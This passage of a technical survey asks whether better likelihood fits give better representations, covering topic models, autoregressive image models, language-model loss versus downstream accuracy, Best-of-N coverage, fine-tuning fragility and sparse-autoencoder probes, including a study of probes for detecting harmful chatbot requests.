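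Tinati and Tu also calculate that, for s = 1, fitting a representation starts to help once there are more than a third as many unlabelled points as labelled ones, or 667 here. At 1,000,000 unlabelled points, about 94% of the remaining error comes from the first term, so more unlabelled data would hardly help, while doubling the labels would nearly halve the error.

To get these results, Tinati and Tu track BBᵀ rather than B. An estimate of B doesn't converge to one value as the data grow, because every rotation fits equally well, but BBᵀ is the same for all rotations. They then show that least squares gives the same predictions whichever rotation the first step returns.

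### How restrictive the assumptions are

The guarantee requires the true model to belong to the class Φ. If it doesn't, maximum likelihood still finds the closest distribution in KL divergence, but its h may not be the one that the label depends on. Suppose viewers differ in both genre and language, and the service fits a model with only two types. If viewing depends mostly on language and acceptance mostly on genre, maximum likelihood will favour dividing viewers by language, even though dividing them by genre would predict acceptance better. The theory also assumes that the first step finds the global maximum of the likelihood, which training may not do.

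The result for Gaussian mixtures requires the clusters to be especially far apart. With K clusters in d dimensions and noise of standard deviation 1, the cluster centres must be at least 100√(d log K) apart. For d = 100 and K = 10, that is about 1,500 standard deviations, while two points from the same cluster are typically about 14 apart. Under this condition, the excess risk is of order √(dK/m) + √(K/n), compared with √(dK/n) using labelled data alone.

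But a learner with only the labelled points could also find these clusters by grouping the points by distance. It could then take a vote on the label in each group, and would need only enough labels to cover the ten clusters. The theorem compares two upper bounds, so it doesn't show that every method without unlabelled data does worse. The clusters are also so far apart that the posterior is practically certain, so it makes no difference whether the predictor uses the posterior's average or its mode.

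The factor model doesn't need such extreme separation, but weak factors are still a problem. In Lemma 4.2 of Ge and colleagues, κ is proportional to (σ_max + 1)⁴ / σ_min³, where σ_max is the largest singular value of B. Reducing the weakest factor from strength 1 to 0.1 while the strongest stays at 1 makes κ 1,000 times larger.

### How large should the representation be?

Tinati and Tu's limit holds d fixed while the data grow, so it poorly describes small data sets with many variables. In *Optimal Representation Size*, Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) let the number of variables grow with the data. They fit the representation by PCA on n_u unlabelled points and the predictor by linear regression on n_l labelled points. Their model assumes that the data vary unusually strongly in one direction.

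The first principal component may not point in that direction if there are too few unlabelled points. In the notation of the factor model, the squared cosine of the angle between them is

(1 − γ/s⁴) / (1 + γ/s²), with γ = d/m,

and zero if this is negative. For d = 1,000 and s = 1, it is 0.998 with a million unlabelled points and 0.33 with 2,000. With 1,000 or fewer, the component contains no information about the true direction. At Tinati and Tu's threshold of 667 points, then, the two-step method would beat least squares only because it uses few features, and not because it has found the factors.

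Njaradi and colleagues derive the number of components that gives the lowest error on new data. If the task depends on the direction of high variance, there are three cases:

- With few points of either kind, it is best to keep nearly all the components, since PCA can't tell which ones matter.
- With many unlabelled points and few labels, it is best to keep only a few.
- With many labels, regression can sort out the components itself, and compression helps little.

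They also find that, over a broad range of sample sizes, one more unlabelled point reduces the error more than one more label. Noisier labels favour smaller representations. If the task is poorly aligned with the direction of high variance, larger representations are better, because a small one can discard the entry that the label depends on.

Linear autoencoders trained on synthetic data closely followed these predictions, and so did nonlinear ones, except when there were few unlabelled points. Njaradi and colleagues then tested public checkpoints of the Pythia language models from throughout training, using the amount of training as a stand-in for n_u. They applied PCA to the models' representations and trained linear probes to classify the sentiment of sentences. With 2,000 labelled sentences, the models with more training did best with stronger compression, and with larger labelled sets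 compression helped little or not at all. But with only about 100 labels, where the strongest compression is best in the theory's simplest case, the best representation was large again. They attribute this to sentiment being only weakly aligned with the directions in which the representations vary most.

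## Do models with better likelihood do better on later tasks?

There is no practical way to check the informative condition of Ge and colleagues for large neural networks, so answering the question requires experiments that measure both a model's fit and its results on a later task. The choice of models to compare matters, because models of one family share a design and training recipe and differ in size or length of training, while models from different families may differ in everything.

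### Topic models and human readers

Researchers used to compare topic models by held-out likelihood and assume that the topics would make sense to a reader. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested that assumption with paid online workers. They fitted three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles, for 18 models in total. They held out a fifth of the documents.

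Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) is the standard topic model, with a Dirichlet prior on each document's topic proportions. The correlated topic model (CTM) uses a prior that can represent which topics tend to occur together. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) has no prior and treats each document's topic proportions as free parameters. The table gives their held-out scores in nats per word.

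| Articles and number of topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 50 | −7.321 | −7.334 | −7.338 |
| *New York Times*, 100 | −7.276 | −7.265 | −7.283 |
| *New York Times*, 150 | −7.248 | −7.247 | −7.238 |
| Wikipedia, 50 | −7.526 | −7.533 | −7.538 |
| Wikipedia, 100 | −7.463 | −7.439 | −7.475 |
| Wikipedia, 150 | −7.427 | −7.387 | −7.436 |

More topics always gave a better score. CTM had the best score in three of the six rows. Its largest lead over LDA was 0.04 nats per word, or about 12 nats for an average-length Wikipedia article.

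The workers did two tasks. In word intrusion, a worker sees a topic's five most probable words mixed with an intruder, a word that is rare in that topic but common in another, and has to pick out the intruder. In a coherent topic the intruder is easy to spot, like "apple" in a list of animals. Eight workers did each item, and guessing would be right one time in six. In topic intrusion, a worker reads the start of an article and sees four topics, three that the model weighted highest for that article and one that it gave a low weight, and has to find the low-weight topic. This task tests the encoder, because the weights are the model's estimate of h.

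Models with higher likelihood did not produce topics that people understood better, either within one kind of model or across kinds. CTM did worst on both word intrusion and topic intrusion, and LDA usually did best on word intrusion. Within each kind of model, word intrusion got harder as likelihood rose, apparently because models with many topics split them too finely for readers. Topic intrusion scores barely changed with the number of topics for LDA and pLSI, and fell for CTM.

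The evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests, though. Each trend within a model comes from three fits per collection of articles. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that the task's design may put CTM at a disadvantage, because an intruder from a closely related topic is hard to spot even if both topics are good.

The likelihood side has a problem too. Chang and colleagues didn't sum over h. They estimated a test document's topic proportions ĥ and scored its words by log p(x|ĥ). Averaged over the exact posterior, log p(x|h) equals

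log p(x) + KL(p(h|x)‖p(h)),

and plugging in the posterior mean gives a value at least that high. The score is therefore closer to the negative of the distortion D than to the log-likelihood. It favours models that put a lot of information into h, because it leaves out the rate. A ranking by actual likelihood might look different.

Later work mostly dropped likelihood instead of rerunning the comparison. *LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (2024) describes a shift towards judging topics and document representations directly, with automatic coherence scores that measure how often a topic's top words occur together. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) questions these scores by comparing them with people's judgements of three models, and finds that the judgements depend on the question asked. D-VAE, a neural topic model, did better on word intrusion, while a version of LDA got better direct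 ratings. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) repeats word intrusion on a specialised collection of texts and notes that human evaluation is still rare. It adds a task in which people judge whether a set of words mixes two topics, because a model's topics can be coherent but nearly all the same.

### Image models that predict pixels

For an autoregressive image model, log p(x) is a sum of log-probabilities, one per pixel, so it can be computed exactly instead of estimated with a bound. The model has no hidden variable h, so the representation comes from the network's intermediate activations, usually those of one layer averaged over the image.

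Chen, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained such models, called iGPT, on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels (*Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, 2020). They ran linear probes on models of three sizes at five points in training, from 65,000 to a million steps. For every size, probe accuracy rose as validation loss fell. At the end of training, a probe on the best layer reached an ImageNet accuracy of 41.9% for the model with 76 million parameters, 54.5% for 455 million and 60.3% for 1.4 billion.

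Among models of the same size, those with better likelihood had better features. But probes on larger models were more accurate than probes on smaller ones with the same validation loss, so likelihood didn't fully determine feature quality across sizes.

The best features were in the middle of the network. On CIFAR-10, the 1.4-billion-parameter model reached 96.3% accuracy, far above the 68% of the δ-VAE's codes. Using its last layer lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Chen, Radford and colleagues suggest that the early layers gather an overall picture of the image and the later ones use it to predict the next pixel, somewhat like an encoder followed by a decoder. If that's right, maximum likelihood produces an encoder here, but a user needs labels to find the layer where it ends.

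El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues at Apple scaled this up in *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (2024) with models called AIM, which predict square patches instead of single pixels. They trained the models on 2 billion web images with some ImageNet mixed in. The loss is the squared error on each patch after rescaling its pixels, which is a negative Gaussian log-likelihood with fixed variance, up to constants. In the table, the losses come from a later version of the paper, and the last column averages 15 recognition benchmarks.

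| Parameters | Validation loss | ImageNet, last layer | ImageNet, best layer | 15 benchmarks, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.3119 | 78.5% | 79.4% | 75.6% |
| 1.2 billion | 0.3084 | 80.6% | 82.3% | 76.9% |
| 2.7 billion | 0.3039 | 82.2% | 83.3% | 77.6% |
| 6.5 billion | 0.2989 | 82.4% | 84.0% | 77.8% |

Models with lower loss have higher accuracy in every column. However, the drops in loss got slightly larger from each model to the next, while the gains on the 15 benchmarks shrank from 1.3 points to 0.7 and then 0.2. Part of the largest model's improvement in loss apparently came from modeling details that the benchmarks don't use, or that its last layer no longer represents. The best features in that model came from layer 20 of 32.

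Changing anything other than model size further weakened the relation between likelihood and accuracy. The smallest model reached about the same validation loss whether it was trained only on ImageNet or only on web images, but it scored 73.5% on the 15 benchmarks with ImageNet and 74.5% with web images. Changing what the model predicts had a larger effect. In a test on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 78.2% when the model predicted pixels rescaled within each patch instead of raw pixels. Rescaling discards a patch's overall brightness and contrast, so this model represents less of x but has better features. El-Nouby and colleagues also raised accuracy from 75.4% to 78.2% by adding layers on top of the network during training and discarding them afterwards. They suspect that these layers take over the low-level work of predicting exact pixels.

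More recently, in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether choosing a model by its loss gives the right model for later tasks. They trained 35 next-pixel models at each of three image sizes, starting from designs with 10 million to 449 million parameters. They then found the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more training images, first for the loss, then for the best-layer linear probe, and then for completing the bottom half of a picture.

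At 32 by 32 pixels, the best division for the loss was roughly the best one for the probe. Picture completion needed far more data, and the optimal amount grew three to five times faster than for classification. A researcher who chose a model by its loss would do reasonably well at classification and poorly at generation. This fits Marion and Wu's finding that held-out loss was a poor guide to image quality, though one might expect the reverse from a generative objective.

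Yan and colleagues extrapolate that next-pixel models would need about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to reach 80% accuracy on ImageNet. DINO, which never estimates p(x), reached about that accuracy with 2.1 × 10²⁰, nearly 5,000 times fewer.

Likelihood therefore gives little guidance when comparing different families of models. DINOv2, the successor to DINO, has no likelihood to compare with AIM's, but it averaged 81.9% on the 15 benchmarks, while the largest AIM model averaged 79.6% using its best layer. DINOv2 did use higher-resolution images.

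Jia, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Estimation of Target Task Performance from Unsupervised Pretext Task*, explain why doing well on a training objective isn't enough. They study objectives built on an assumption, such as that rotating an image doesn't change its label. Let a be the fraction of cases in which the model fails to satisfy the assumption, b the fraction of the rest in which the assumption is false, and c the fraction of what remains in which the model satisfies a true assumption and still gets the label wrong. The error on the later task is then at most

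1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c).

The training objective reduces only a. With a = 0.02, b = 0.05 and c = 0.30, the bound is 0.348, and halving a lowers it only to 0.342. For handwritten digits, b is the problem, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. Jia and colleagues estimated the three quantities from 5 labelled and 50 unlabelled examples per class. Across more than 100 objectives, the estimates correlated strongly with final accuracy.

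### What a probe score measures

Most of the image results are probe accuracies, which can depend as much on the probe as on the model, even though changing the probe or the features it receives has no effect on p(x). El-Nouby and colleagues mostly used an "attentive" probe, which first learns how much weight to give each patch of the image. For their smallest model, this adds about 4.7 million trained parameters. On the same frozen network, trained on ImageNet, a linear probe got 70.0% and the attentive one 78.2%. This 8-point gap is twice the gain from making the model eleven times larger. The largest iGPT model went from 68.7% to 72.0% when its probe received 15,360 features instead of 3,072.

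A linear probe can also score highly on a representation that isn't organised around the variable being probed. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, start from the old result that a weighted sum of enough random nonlinear functions of an input can approximate almost any smooth function of that input. In their simulation with two hidden variables, a linear probe on an untrained network recovered both variables almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide.

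They therefore also run the regression in the other direction, to measure how much of the representation's variance the hidden variables h explain. Suppose a representation has 100 independent entries of equal variance, and two of them are the hidden variables. The ordinary probe explains 100% of the variance of h, but h explains only 2% of the variance of the representation. In the simulation, all the networks trained to report h decoded it perfectly, but h explained 99% of the variance of their representations when training penalised large weights and 78% when it didn't.

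For a realistic test, they drew 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, with people and animals in known positions, and passed them through DINOv3, a recent encoder in the DINO line. A linear probe on the representation explained 88% of the variance in the positions, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the representation. For an untrained copy of the network, the figures were 33% and 2%. Tuning the linear probe's penalty raised the 33% to 66%, even though the network was untrained.

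Probes trained on one drawing style transferred only partly to the other. With features averaged over the image's patches, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. For the untrained network, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The positions could be decoded more accurately from larger DINOv3 models, with the explained variance rising from 85.5% to 91.4%, but they accounted for less of the representation (16.9%, down from 25.7%).

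Some of the larger iGPT models' advantage at equal loss could come from their width rather than from better features. The three models in the loss comparison had 512, 1,024 and 1,536 features per layer, and linear probes do better on wider representations even when they are random. Probing an untrained network of each width would show how much of the advantage comes from width.

This is fine if the later task is a linear classifier with plenty of labels, because the probe score measures performance on that task. But it is a problem for conclusions about whether the model has recovered h, and probably for tasks with few labels, where a factor that accounts for little of the variance is at a disadvantage for the same reason that stretching a code does damage. The ImageNet probes had more than a million labels, so they don't test the few-label case.

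### Language models: usually yes

Language models are also autoregressive and have no explicit h. Researchers sometimes use their activations as a representation, as in the Pythia probes by Njaradi and colleagues, but more often they have the model answer questions directly or train it further.

There is good reason to expect lower loss to help with later tasks, because many of them are already part of predicting text. For example, a model has to get a worked calculation right to give its next line a high probability. But the loss is an average over all tokens (words or parts of words). If 1% of them are mathematics, an improvement of 0.1 nats per token on mathematics lowers the average by only 0.001 nats, which is easy to overlook.

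In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with AdamW, a standard optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters), and with their own method, Nexus. The table gives the loss on held-out pretraining text, the average loss on later tasks, and the average accuracy on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The first figure in each cell is for AdamW and the second is for Nexus.

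| Model | Pretraining loss | Later-task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 1.826 / 1.826 | 1.786 / 1.758 | 21.9% / 23.6% |
| 3 billion | 1.606 / 1.602 | 1.633 / 1.601 | 37.1% / 40.3% |
| 3 billion, trained twice as long | 1.591 / 1.588 | 1.623 / 1.593 | 38.0% / 41.7% |
| 3 billion, different learning-rate schedule | 1.526 / 1.528 | 1.572 / 1.541 | 41.0% / 43.4% |

With AdamW alone, every drop in pretraining loss came with lower loss and higher accuracy on later tasks, whether the drop came from a larger model, longer training or a better schedule. The relation also held when the optimiser changed. Switching to Muon lowered pretraining loss by 0.029 and raised average accuracy by 2.3 points, and a plot of later-task loss against pretraining loss gave almost the same curve for both optimisers.

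These models all share the same design and training text. Loss per token is hard to compare between unrelated language models because it depends on how each model splits text into tokens and on which text the experimenter scores.

### Same loss, different results

The Nexus columns are the exception. The pretraining losses differ by at most 0.004 nats, but the later-task loss is about 0.03 lower each time. On the AdamW curve, lowering the later-task loss that much would take a drop of roughly 0.04 nats in pretraining loss, about half the drop from the better schedule.

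Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of sources in the training text. Two models can have the same average loss even though one is near the best parameters for every source and the other is a compromise between distant optima. Nexus updates a scratch copy of the model one batch at a time, then passes the total change to the main optimiser as if it were a gradient. Each later batch's gradient is therefore computed after the earlier batches have moved the parameters, which favours parameters where the gradients from different sources point in similar directions.

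The effect on later tasks looks solid, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker. The distance from the trained parameters to the nearest optimum for each task fell by less than 3%, and for one coding test it rose slightly. In the simplest theorem, the advantage also shrinks in proportion to the number of sources. Results on single benchmarks were noisy. On GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, Nexus raised accuracy from 44% to 59% in the main run and from 54% to 62% with longer training. With the other schedule, Nexus got 59% and AdamW got 60%.

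Raising the share of mathematics in the training text from 10% to 70% shrank Nexus's advantage on maths tests and increased its advantage on general knowledge from 1.1 to 5.8 points. The method seems to help most on material that contributes little to the average loss.

### What further training needs

Averages also leave out information that matters when people plan to sample many answers from a model. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies Best-of-N, which draws N answers to a question and keeps the best. Earlier studies found that a model's Best-of-N results are a good predictor of its performance after reinforcement learning.

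Suppose two models answer questions that each have one right answer. Model 1 gives the right answer probability e⁻², or 0.135, on every question, so its loss is 2 nats. Model 2 is practically certain of the right answer on 90% of questions but gives it probability e⁻¹⁰, or 0.000045, on the rest, so its average loss is 1 nat. With one attempt per question, Model 1 gets 13.5% right and Model 2 gets 90%. With 1,000 attempts per question, Model 1 gets practically every question right at least once, while Model 2 still gets only about 90%. Model 2 is therefore the worse starting point when many attempts are allowed, even though its likelihood is better.

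Chen, Huang and colleagues call the relevant quantity the coverage profile. It is the probability, over answers drawn from the data, that the model makes the answer at least N times less likely than the data do. The KL divergence is the mean of the log of that ratio, while coverage depends on its upper tail. They prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to work. The KL divergence limits it only loosely:

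coverage failure at N ≤ KL / log(N/e).

With a KL divergence of 2 nats and 1,000 attempts, this allows failure on up to 34% of answers.

One study trained models on a graph puzzle and tracked their KL divergence and coverage. KL divergence fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted the success rate better than KL divergence did, and choosing a checkpoint by a tournament designed around coverage gave a better model than choosing the one with the lowest KL divergence.

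None of this is evidence against training by maximum likelihood. Most of the paper's theory explains why maximum likelihood gives good coverage even when the KL divergence is large. For example, if an event has probability 1% and never occurs in the training data, the maximum-likelihood model gives it probability zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the coverage failure is only 1%. In practice, nobody can compute coverage exactly on real text, because it depends on the true distribution.

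Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrower set of examples, can even reverse the relation. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained public checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always gave better results. Afterward, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. It did about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to have caused the drop.

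Their explanation is that long pretraining makes a model more fragile. They trained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on up to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished weights. For a fixed amount of noise, the damage grew steadily with the length of pretraining. For small noise of variance γ² in each parameter, the expected loss afterwards is roughly

L(θ) + ½γ² × (the sum of the curvatures of L at θ).

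Longer pretraining lowers the first term, but the experiments suggest that it raises the second. The total therefore falls at first and then rises, and the rise starts sooner when the weights change more. The held-out loss doesn't show this rise because it measures only L(θ). A linear probe wouldn't show it either, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

Springer and colleagues didn't see the effect in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, while the smaller model started to get worse at about 2,500. If the effect depends on this ratio, which they haven't shown, a 7-billion-parameter model would start to get worse at around 17 trillion tokens, compared with the 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama-3-8B.

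## Do sparse autoencoder features help classifiers of language-model activations?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained without labels on a language model's internal activations. Here, each data point x is the model's activation vector at one token. The SAE describes x as a weighted sum of a few learned directions from a dictionary of thousands or even millions, and the weights form the code h. In the best cases, an entry of h responds to a single concept, such as Arabic text or the Golden Gate Bridge, so researchers use SAEs to look for concepts inside language models.

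People train SAEs to fit x and hope that h will be useful, so SAEs are a test of whether fitting the data also produces a useful representation. A plain linear probe on x is a strong baseline because it already works well for many concepts.

### A sparse-coding model with a one-step encoder

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard design. The encoder and decoder are

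h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E) and x̂ = W_D h + b_D,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |h_j|.

This is twice the sparse-coding objective with λ = 2σ²β, except that h must be non-negative. Here σ² is the noise variance and β is the rate of the Laplace prior. The objective is therefore the negative log of the joint probability of x and h, up to scale and a constant. As in sparse coding, training has to keep the dictionary columns at a fixed length.

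For a given x and dictionary, the h that minimises this loss is the posterior mode. ISTA finds it in many steps, and the SAE's encoder tries to find it in one. If the columns are at right angles, one step is enough, because soft-thresholding then gives the mode and has exactly the encoder's form. If the columns overlap, one step can miss it. In the earlier example with columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 0), the mode was (1.5, 0), but a single soft-thresholding step gives (1.5, 0.7) because it ignores that the first column already explains x's overlap with the second.

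The common top-k variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of W_E x + b_E. In probability terms, the prior becomes flat over codes with at most k non-zero entries and gives all other codes zero probability. The user sets the sparsity directly by choosing k, and no penalty pulls the remaining entries towards zero.

### What one step can't do

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the one-step encoder can't recover every sparse code, even when a better method could. Suppose x has M entries, the dictionary has N > M columns, and two or more features can be active at once. If feature 1 is active with strength 1, entry 1 of the code should be 1, and it should stay 1 when feature 2 is also active, whatever its strength. Before the ReLU the encoder is linear, so feature 2 must contribute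 nothing to entry 1. The same holds for every pair of features, so the encoder would need to compute N linearly independent functions of x, which is impossible because x has only M entries. The argument also applies to top-k, because top-k doesn't change the entries it keeps.

This is a worst-case result about exact recovery of all sparse codes. An encoder can still be nearly right on most inputs, and the proof does not apply to encoders with more layers.

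O'Neill and colleagues compared sparse coding with SAEs on generated data with 16 hidden features, 3 of them active at a time, compressed into 8 dimensions. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, the correlation between true and inferred codes was over 10% higher for sparse coding than for the SAE. An encoder with a hidden layer was only slightly better than the SAE on this test, but nearly 10% better when the methods were given the true dictionary.

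O'Neill and colleagues also trained three methods on 768-dimensional activations from GPT-2 Small, with a dictionary of 16,896 columns. A second language model tried to predict where each feature would be active from a written description of it. The median score, out of 1, was about 0.6 for both the SAE and iterative inference, and 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer. Iterative inference therefore gave features no more interpretable than the SAE's, although O'Neill and colleagues say they had not tuned it for this scale.

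The amount of extra computation depends on the method, although the paper describes it as minimal. By its formulas, encoding and reconstructing one GPT-2 activation takes about 52 million arithmetic operations with the SAE, 324 million with the hidden layer, and 5.2 billion with 100 steps of iterative inference.

Two papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about how much the encoder matters. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* kept trained dictionaries fixed and replaced the encoder with a search that adds one dictionary column at a time. It measured loss recovered, a score for how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces x. The score is 1 if predictions are as good as with x itself and 0 if they are as bad as with x replaced by zeros. With the smallest dictionaries, the search raised the score by 0.073 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.118 on Llama-3.2-1B.

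Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, made the same kind of swap on synthetic data, using FISTA, and it did not close the gap. They tested whether the code found the true features in combinations absent from training. FISTA recovered them almost perfectly with the true dictionary, but not with the SAE's, because the learned columns pointed in substantially wrong directions. These results are compatible, since a better search can improve the reconstruction even when the columns represent the wrong things. For a classifier that needs the right concepts, the dictionary is probably the bigger problem.

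### Probing against plain baselines

The code h can't add information to x, but it could make that information easier for a classifier to use. Barin-Pacela and colleagues roughly calculate that, with a million concepts and 100 active at once, recovering the code takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical language model has around 4,000. But these estimates are for recovering the whole code, and a classifier usually needs only one concept.

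In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They took activations from Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. For the SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were logistic regression, logistic regression after PCA, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all applied directly to the activations.

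Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data, since picking the best of many SAE probes by test score would overstate their performance. They then asked whether adding SAE probes to the options raised the test AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

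With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average AUC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then cut the training set to as few as two examples, and separately varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain at any setting. They also brought no meaningful average gain over logistic regression when up to half of the training labels were flipped. Scarce labels are where Arora and Risteski expect a good encoder to help.

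SAE probes also did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English texts but only 0.64 in French texts. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage on one dataset for SAE probes that used each feature's maximum value over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this method on a random subset of their tasks.

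| SAE probe | Baselines on x | Tasks where the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Last token, or a probe that learns which tokens to weight | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent gain from using all the tokens disappeared once the baseline could use them too. According to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), this doesn't explain every positive result, because studies also differ in their features, classifiers and baselines.

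### Does a better fit give better features?

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, mostly to compare the designs on Gemma-2-2B. They scored each SAE on eight measures, including loss recovered and the performance of a probe limited to one feature, averaged over 35 classification tasks.

Better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably lead to better scores on other measures. With fewer than 100 active features per token, the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, ranked fifth of seven on reconstruction but best on five of the eight measures, including the single-feature probe. Probe scores fell within a narrow range, so its lead on the probe is less impressive than its lead on separating concepts.

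One reason for the mismatch is feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature would have to activate both for a pig. If the "mammal" feature instead means "mammal except pig", the SAE can reconstruct x equally well with one active feature and a smaller penalty. The training loss is therefore lower for a code in which the obvious feature for detecting mammals misses pigs. For most designs, larger dictionaries improved reconstruction but made absorption worse.

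An SAE with unlimited width could memorise the data, like the model in the film service example, by giving every activation its own column and reconstructing it perfectly with one active feature.

Newer SAE designs have not consistently improved probes by much. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probe scores that was not statistically significant. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), fine-tuning improved reconstruction but barely changed average probe accuracy, from 93.69% to 93.71%. The design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat other SAEs clearly on the SAEBench probing tasks but only marginally on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues.

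Some of the probing score doesn't come from learning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with ones whose encoder or decoder stayed at random values. On probes with five features, the partly random SAEs scored only 3–8% lower. Similarly, Kutluozen and colleagues got high probe scores from untrained networks.

### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They expected a probe on a few SAE features to ignore accidental patterns in the training data, and so to work better on new kinds of request.

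The probes trained on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, drawn from a set of harmful requests and a set of ordinary instructions. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, texts meant to trick the model into complying. Some innocent prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmful-looking innocent prompts that were not in the training data.

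A linear probe on the activations x had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. Probes on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes on several features did almost perfectly on familiar data but clearly worse on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

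Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction x̂, which removes any disadvantage from using few features. Compared with a probe on x, the AUC was 0.002 lower on familiar data and 0.048 lower on new prompts. On the new prompts, the probe on x misranked about one pair in 1,000 and the probe on x̂ about one in 20, so the SAE had discarded information needed for the task. The team cited this and other negative results when it made SAE research a lower priority. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) later described the team's turn away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely.

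The baseline scored 0.999, so an SAE could at best have matched it. Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on SAEBench, objected more broadly that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not beat a dense probe. In Marks's view, the experiment therefore mainly tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) partly answers this question using synthetic activations whose true features are known. Each label is one true feature, so a perfect SAE would predict it correctly from one entry of h. The best SAE reached an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.88 out of 1, while linear probes on the activations averaged 0.974. Current SAEs therefore do worse than probes even on concepts that suit them. The probes were trained on about 1.6 million labelled activations, so this is weak evidence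 about tasks with few labels.

### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these tests use SAEs for the wrong task. Harmful intent and basketball players are known concepts, and a supervised probe is the natural tool when a researcher can name a concept and label examples of it. SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts the researcher doesn't already know, such as what makes people click on news headlines. The SAE extracts features without labels, the researcher keeps those that predict clicks, and a language model describes each one from the texts that activate it most.

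h can be less accurate for this use than for classification. A feature that misses some pigs can still suggest to a researcher that animals matter, and the researcher can then label examples and train an ordinary probe.

The harmful-intent project had one success of this kind. A feature that seemed to respond to question marks separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the main comparison, which also helped the linear probe. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone.

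Kantamneni and colleagues likewise found a feature that exposed wrong labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and another that revealed that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI writing ended in a full stop more often. They could get both insights from logistic regression too. For the second, they ran the trained classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and saw that it responded most to punctuation. But an SAE can separate several independent patterns, whereas a classifier gives one direction per task. Many SAE features also already have public descriptions.

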